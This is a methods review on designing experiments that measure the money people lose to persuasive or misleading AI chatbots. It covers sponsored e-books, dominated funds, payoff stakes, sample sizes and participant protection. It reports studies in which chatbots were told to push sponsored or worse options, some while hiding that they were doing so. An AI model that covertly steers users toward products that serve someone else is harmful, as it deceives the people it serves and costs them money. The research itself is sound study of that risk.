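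A paid version would be simple to build. The researcher could give each participant £5 to spend over several rounds and let them keep what is left. One tracker costs £1. Another does the same thing for 60p now and 10p in each of eight later rounds, or £1.40 in total. Anyone the chatbot persuades to buy the subscription pays 40p more for the same thing, and a taste for risk can't explain the choice because neither option involves any risk.

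### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a real choice with no right answer. Each of the 2,012 participants, all American e-book readers, picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored".

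| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

About 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so persuasion had a very large effect and conversation alone had little. The labels made no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one, and the group with labels took part some weeks after the group without them. Labels that point to specific products may therefore help a little, though more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

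The share of readers who chose a sponsored book measures influence, not harm. Because sponsorship was random, sponsored books were as good as the others on average. Steering presumably moved some readers away from a book that suited them better, but the experiment doesn't show which book that was.

Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much participants valued their chosen books by offering to swap them for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because people would have given up books they didn't want. A single price isn't enough to support that conclusion, because someone persuaded to switch from a book worth $5 to her to one worth $2 would turn down $1 for either. The offer also came soon after the sales pitch, when a book may have seemed more appealing than it would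 a week later.

Participants chose between their book and $1 again after learning which books had been sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points with the search page. Someone who switched had given up $1 for a book that she now thought was worth less than that. Keeping it would have lost her at most $1, so if nobody switched the other way, these reversals represent a loss of no more than about 5 cents per participant. Some may have switched out of annoyance instead. The calculation also leaves out everyone who ended up with a worse book but still preferred it to $1.

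A better design would measure the harm in money. The researcher could record which book each person was about to pick before the chatbot made its pitch. Some days later, the researcher could show the person neutral descriptions of that book and the one they finally chose, and use a randomly drawn price to learn how much each is worth to them. If the first book is worth $4 to them and the second $2.50, the steering cost them $1.50 by their own standards.

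Participants never received the e-books because of practical problems that emerged after data collection. Instead, the researchers paid everyone who had kept a book its retail price in cash. This doesn't affect the results, because people had made their choices expecting a real book. It also treated participants more generously than Google DeepMind's study, which used invented investments. Researchers should still test that they can deliver a product before promising it.

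### Building a test from dominated options

A dominated option gives the clearest measure of harm, but only if people sometimes choose it. If the worse option is obvious, no chatbot will persuade anyone to take it. If nobody can tell which is worse, people will follow any advice, and the test measures little except obedience. The two funds fall between these extremes, since about a third of people choose the worse fund unaided.

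Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026), in *Agentic Marketing*, registered a trial that uses much simpler options. They plan to have 200 Americans make 20 choices between two lotteries, one strictly better than the other. Each pair appears once in a neutral format and once with a sales technique applied to the worse lottery, such as selecting it in advance or making information harder to find. A computer then plays out one choice for a bonus of up to $2.60. AI models are given the same pairs, to test whether these techniques would also influence an AI that shops on someone's behalf. The registration contains no results, but the design would let the researchers calculate the money lost through each mistake, whether a person or an AI makes it.

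Dominated products are also sold outside the laboratory. Greubel and colleagues cite research on Indian insurance agents who recommended strictly worse policies because the agents earned more from them, and on American brokers who sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities. They propose that firms check AI advice for such cases. If two products offer the same benefits but one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, the firm should not recommend the worse product without recording a reason that applies to that customer.

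An auditor could run this check on a chatbot's recommendations without recruiting participants. But many bad recommendations involve no dominated product, and to judge those the auditor would need to know what the customer wants, including her attitude to risk.

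## Judging whether the stakes were large enough

When the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse fund, about two-thirds of investors chose it. That share doesn't show how much the advice cost them. An investor could expect to earn around £2 from the task, and she could expect almost all of it whichever fund she picked.

### The cost of a mistake

A large prize gives people little reason to choose carefully if a bad choice earns nearly as much as a good one. The money lost by choosing badly is therefore a better guide to the stakes than the size of the prize. Greubel and colleagues don't report this loss in money, so the figures here are calculated from their parameters.

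The index multiplies an investor's money by 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.18 per period on average. One unit invested in each of the six periods therefore grows to an average of

1.18 + 1.18² + … + 1.18⁶ ≈ 11.14 units.

The average loss from choosing the wrong fund is |4 − 0.06x| × 11.14 units, where x is the amount invested per period and four units are worth 1p.

| Units invested per period | Average earnings with the better fund | Average loss with the worse fund |
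|---|---|---|
| 15 | £1.60 | 8.6p |
| 45 | £1.91 | 3.6p |
| 66 | £2.13 | 0.1p |
| 100 | £2.54 | 5.6p |

An investor with 100 units could expect to lose about 5.6p by choosing badly. The chatbot's bad advice lowered the share of people who chose well by 29 percentage points, so the average harm would have been about 1.6p per person if everyone had invested 100 units, and about 1.1p with 45 units. Participants earned an average of £4.46 for a session that typically lasted 14 minutes, so 5.6p was about ten seconds' pay. A human adviser earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund, about 45 times that 5.6p loss.

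A payoff is flat when a sizeable mistake costs almost nothing. With flat payoffs, investors may have followed the chatbot because checking its advice wasn't worth the trouble, but they could only have learned how little they stood to lose by comparing the fees, which would also have shown them the right answer. Investors who hadn't compared the fees may have thought much more was at stake.

Investors chose better when mistakes cost more. For each extra unit between an investor's amount and the threshold of 66.7, the chance of choosing well was 0.4 percentage points higher. Investors may have tried harder when more was at stake, or a larger gap may have been easier to see.

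### Flatness in scoring rules

Scoring rules also penalize small errors very little. Under the quadratic and binarized rules, a report that is off by 10 percentage points costs 1% of the prize, or 8 cents of the $8 that Danz and colleagues offered.

The real incentive was even weaker because participants made three guesses in each of ten rounds, and the researchers paid for only one guess in each of two rounds. Any single guess had a 1-in-15 chance of counting, so a 10-point error cost about half a cent on average. Danz and colleagues call the cost of such errors trivially small for anyone tempted to move their guess towards 50%.

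An error of 30 points costs nine times as much as an error of 10, so a scoring rule gives people some reason to avoid being badly misled. But a researcher who finds that advice moved beliefs by only five points should check that the effect isn't due to careless reporting, for example by asking people about events with known odds.

### Harrison's critique and the reply

The best-known dispute about flat payoffs concerned auctions. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Experimenters had found that people bid more than the simplest theory predicts, and many took this as evidence against the theory. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) argued that researchers should look at how much money people lose in expectation, not how far their bids are from the prediction. He concluded that the evidence was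 too weak by that standard to reject the theory.

Suppose four people bid for an object. Each privately knows what it is worth to her, a random sum between $0 and $10. If the others bid three-quarters of their values, someone who cares only about her average earnings should do the same. With a value of $5, she should bid $3.75, which earns her 15.6 cents on average. Bidding $4.25 earns her 13.6 cents. Overbidding by 50 cents costs her only 2 cents on average because she is unlikely to win with either bid.

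Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose auctions Harrison had criticised, replied that he had looked only at median losses. A bidder with a middling value rarely wins, so her mistakes cost her almost nothing, but likely winners lose more by theirs. In the example, a bidder with a value of $9 loses about 6 cents by overbidding by 50 cents. In one series of experiments, the bidders in a session together earned $22.48 on average, when they would have earned $48.42 by bidding as the simple theory predicts.

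Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect on bids, and neither did multiplying the payoffs by as much as 20. If anything, bids moved slightly further from the prediction. Larger payoffs should have brought bids down if people were overbidding because it cost them little.

Cox and colleagues still think it useful to calculate forgone earnings when designing an experiment. They point out that someone who wants only money will choose the option that pays most, even if the difference is tiny. If the size of the loss affects people's choices, they must also want something else, such as to avoid effort. People using a chatbot can avoid effort by accepting its answer instead of checking it.

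The dispute also shows why studies of AI advice should report average losses rather than median losses. In the fund experiment, the median investor without advice lost nothing, because 63.7% of that group chose the better fund. If a chatbot raised the share of people making a costly mistake from 10% to 45%, the median loss would still be zero.

### What happens when researchers raise the stakes

In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), the review of 74 experiments that Gneezy cites, Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a small payment changed behaviour more often than increasing an existing one. Payment helped most when effort improved performance. In one study, participants who earned 10 cents per correct item, with bonuses for the best performers, recalled 12.0 of 28 accountants' checks, while unpaid participants recalled 9.8. Payment made little difference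 when participants only had to recognise the items on a list (16.3 against 15.8).

Payment sometimes made people worse at using good advice. In a 1986 experiment, participants predicted which students had won honours and received a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents per correct prediction relied on their own judgement more often and got 63% right. People could resist a chatbot's sound advice in the same way, so higher stakes could reduce the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

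In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) report the largest test of very high stakes. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong. In one, students had to estimate the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive scan, given how rare the disease is and how often the scan errs. The correct answer was about 8%, but people usually guess far too high. Students first answered one type of question without payment, then another type for a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than most of them had to live on in a month.

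The $130 bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the questions, but it barely reduced their errors. In five of the six tasks, the error rate did not differ significantly between the two bonuses, and 40% to 90% of answers were still wrong with the large one. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, where scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers and economics students had expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

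These results make it unlikely that small stakes alone explain mistakes on difficult problems. They don't show how stakes affect persuasion, because nobody in Nairobi received advice. Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to check an answer or ask why the adviser recommends it.

Very large bonuses can also make people perform worse, as they did in experiments Gneezy describes on tasks requiring memory, creativity or dexterity. Stakes affect people's willingness to take risks too. When Holt and Laury multiplied real prizes by 20, 50 or 90, people became considerably more cautious, but multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect.

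### Reliance on AI under different stakes

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro chose questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, one group could consult the AI and the other could not. Half of each group gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and earned nothing for declining to answer. The researchers reminded those participants of the stakes before every question.

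| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They also got more answers right, but still did much worse than people without the AI.

The table gives a rough estimate of the harm in money. With real stakes, people with the AI lost an average of 6.0 cents per question and those without it lost 0.5 cents, so access to the AI cost them 5.5 cents. Applying the same prices to the answers people gave without stakes gives a harm of 6.4 cents. If the published accuracy rates leave out declined questions, the figures are 3.5 and 4.7 cents instead. By either method, an unpaid study would have overstated the harm by about a cent per question, though a difference this small could be due to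 chance.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite tendency. Participants diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and was told the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50 and was told it was life-threatening. The second group took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often.

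Only 52 people remained in the analysis, and the groups differed in bonus, story and target. The £1.50 bonus began to shrink if accuracy fell below 75%, and the £4.50 bonus if it fell below 90%, each over a range of 15 percentage points. If the larger bonus shrank steadily to nothing, each mistake in 40 cases cost 75p between 90% and 75% accuracy and nothing outside that range. A participant offered the larger bonus who knew she was well below 75% had no financial reason to keep trying, so the higher prize may have given some people a weaker incentive than the lower one did.

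An earlier experiment, also titled *Raising the Stakes* (2024), suggested the opposite. Online workers used AI advice to spot fake reviews, and those with more to lose followed it more appropriately. The reward scheme may partly explain such differences, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) develops and tests a model of over-reliance based on a similar idea.

In the registered trial *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures. A right answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one loses 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, assigned at random. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so always following it earns an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per picture, respectively. Only the penalty differs between groups, which avoids the main weakness of Johnson's design. Data collection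 was due to finish in October 2026, and the registration contains no results.

### The direction of the bias

Small stakes probably exaggerate harm when people could detect bad advice with a little effort. An investor who would lose thousands of pounds might work out the fees, compare other funds or ask a friend, but she may not bother for 5.6p. The chatbot in the fund experiment could therefore have less influence on people investing their savings.

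The bias could be in the opposite direction when people can't check the advice. Someone frightened of losing her pension may ask more questions and rely more on the answers, as Johnson's participants seem to have done. She may also become more cautious as the stakes rise, so a chatbot that exaggerates the danger of shares might influence her more than it would influence someone investing a £1 bonus.

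Large stakes don't guarantee good choices. Most of the employees Bhargava and colleagues studied chose dominated health plans even though they were spending their own money. So a researcher can't assume that the effects she measures with pennies at stake would disappear in real life, or that they would stay the same size.

Choosing the wrong fund cost an investor with 100 units 2.2% of her earnings, and the chatbot led 29 more people in every 100 to make a mistake. These percentages may not hold for larger sums, but if they did, the average harm on savings of £50,000 would be about £320 per person.

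The £320 figure could be far too high or far too low. It assumes that people with £50,000 respond to the chatbot in the same way as people with £2.54, and that the gap between real funds resembles the one the researchers chose. Real fees often recur every year, and an extra fee of 0.5% a year reduces a lump sum by about 14% over 30 years. But a real investor might notice the mistake after two years and switch.

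Evidence from other decisions gives more reason for caution. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* interprets Holt and Laury's results as evidence that risky choices with low or imaginary payoffs predict choices with higher payoffs poorly. Gneezy describes a 2025 study in which a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles became more common as the stakes rose. In that study, choices with large imaginary stakes predicted choices with large real stakes better than choices with small real stakes did. That result is hard to reconcile with Holt and Laury's, so researchers have no general formula for predicting behaviour at one level of stakes from behaviour at another.

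### Ways to make mistakes more expensive

Researchers can often increase the payoff loss without increasing the prize. In the fund experiment, doubling all four fees would double the loss from choosing the wrong fund at every level of investment and leave the threshold at 66.7 units. The better fund would then pay an investor with 100 units about £2.30 instead of £2.54, so the experiment would cost less to run. However, the wrong choice might become more obvious, because at 100 units the two funds would cost 18% and 22% instead of 9% and 11%.

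Asking fewer questions also raises the stakes of each one. If one of 30 answers is picked at random for payment, a £1 mistake costs the participant about 3p on average. With five questions, it costs 20p.

A researcher could instead pay only one investor in 100, at 100 times the usual rate. A mistake at 100 units would then cost the person picked about £5.57 on average, but the expected cost before the draw would still be 5.6p. To test whether the larger sum makes people more careful, the researcher should randomly assign some participants to small certain payments and compare the groups.

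Researchers can also run the study where incomes are lower, as Enke and colleagues did. They can afford to pay a month's income as a bonus there, but participants may be more or less familiar with chatbots and financial products than people elsewhere.

Field data show how people act when they risk their own money. A bank could randomly assign customers to two versions of its chatbot, provided that neither steered them towards a worse product, and compare the fees they paid over the following year. Without random assignment, researchers can still use account records to learn how much more people pay for dominated products. They can combine that figure with the effect of advice measured in an experiment, but should report a range, because people may be more or less susceptible to advice when their savings are at stake than they were in the experiment.

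### How many participants are needed

Suppose 64% of people choose well without advice. A researcher needs about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 54% with the usual 5% significance test. She needs about 1,480 in each group to detect a fall to 59%, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required.

Greubel and colleagues had about 300 investors for each combination of adviser and promoted fund. That was plenty to detect the chatbot's 29-point effect, but comparisons between groups of that size may miss differences smaller than about 11 points.

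Testing whether higher stakes weaken a chatbot's influence takes even more people. The researcher needs groups with and without advice at both levels of stakes. Suppose the chatbot lowers the share who choose well from 64% to 34% when stakes are small and from 64% to 44% when they are large. Detecting the 10-point difference between these drops takes about 730 people in each of the four groups, or about 2,900 in total.

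The outcome measure can matter more than the number of participants. If everyone invested 100 units, movements in the index would give their earnings a standard deviation of about 69p. Detecting an average harm of 1.6p would then take about 28,000 people per group using earnings, but only about 45 using the choices themselves. This is another reason to calculate harm from the expected value of each choice.

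Repeated decisions by the same people also make small effects easier to detect. Chupak and colleagues compare each person's accuracy with and without AI. Based on pilot data, 400 people should be enough to detect a difference of 1.9 percentage points. The researchers vary the order because using the AI first may change how people work afterwards.

### Outside AI help

Most experiments on AI advice take place online, where participants can consult another chatbot, and a larger prize gives them more reason to do so. In the fund experiment, GPT-5 mini identified the better fund 99% of the time when it had no instruction to promote a particular fund, so outside help would have been very effective.

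If 20% of the no-advice group had copied the question into another chatbot and followed its answer, the share choosing well would have risen from 63.7% to about 71%, and the measured harm of bad advice would have grown from 29 to 36 points. If instead 20% of the steered investors had sought outside help and nobody in the no-advice group had, the measured harm would have been about 16 points. The direction of the error therefore depends on how many people in each group seek help, and people who already have a chatbot on the screen have less reason to open another.

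Greubel and colleagues looked for signs that human advisers had pasted in chatbot text. The advisers' language was more varied and somewhat easier to read than the chatbots', which suggests that they mostly wrote their own messages. But this check can't detect an investor who asks a chatbot for the answer and then clicks a button.

A researcher can record when participants leave the page or paste text, and ask at the end whether they used outside help, promising that the answer won't affect their pay. She should do this in every group and keep people who admit using AI in the results, since excluding them would weaken the random assignment. When a large prize makes outside help very tempting, a supervised laboratory is better. If the aim is to predict what happens at home, where people can consult several chatbots, the researcher could instead allow outside help and measure how often people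 use it.

### Protecting participants from real losses

Universities usually require an ethics board to approve research on people, and boards are reluctant to let participants leave with less money than they brought. Researchers usually solve this by giving participants a bonus that can only shrink. A participant might start with £5 and lose 50p for each mistake, but never pay any of her own money. Many people dislike losing money they already think of as theirs more than failing to gain the same amount, so the deductions can feel like real losses. *Raising the Stakes* used that tendency to put pressure on its participants.

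The starting bonus must be large enough to cover the mistakes people are likely to make. Chupak and colleagues give people $4.50 at the start of each set of 30 pictures. With the highest penalty, 12 wrong answers in a row would use it up. If a study stops deducting money at zero, further mistakes cost nothing for people who have already lost their bonus.

Taking participants' losses out of a bonus still leaves an ethical problem. If a researcher's chatbot talks someone out of £5 she would otherwise have earned, the researcher has caused a loss, and the problem grows with the stakes. Nobody misled the students in Nairobi, but a study that combined their $130 bonus with a deceptive chatbot could cost some participants a month's income.

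To address the false beliefs, the researcher should debrief participants before they leave by telling them which option the chatbot promoted, showing them why another was better and correcting any false claims it made. People who close the browser early should receive the same explanation by message.

Repaying participants covers the money they lost, and often costs little. The two chatbots in the fund experiment promoted the worse fund to about 570 investors, and about 370 of them chose it. Compensating all of them for their average loss would have cost less than £35 in total.

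The researcher must decide what to promise participants beforehand. Johnson told participants that their bonus depended on accuracy, then paid everyone the full £4.50, explained the deception and asked them to confirm their consent. Gneezy raises a similar case, in which a researcher promises a coin toss and then tells everyone they won. He points out that this is still deception, even though it leaves people better off.

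An honest alternative is to promise participants at least what their decisions earn. That promise remains true if the researcher later tops up the payments of people the chatbot misled. She shouldn't announce the top-up in advance, because participants who expect compensation for following bad advice have less reason to resist it.
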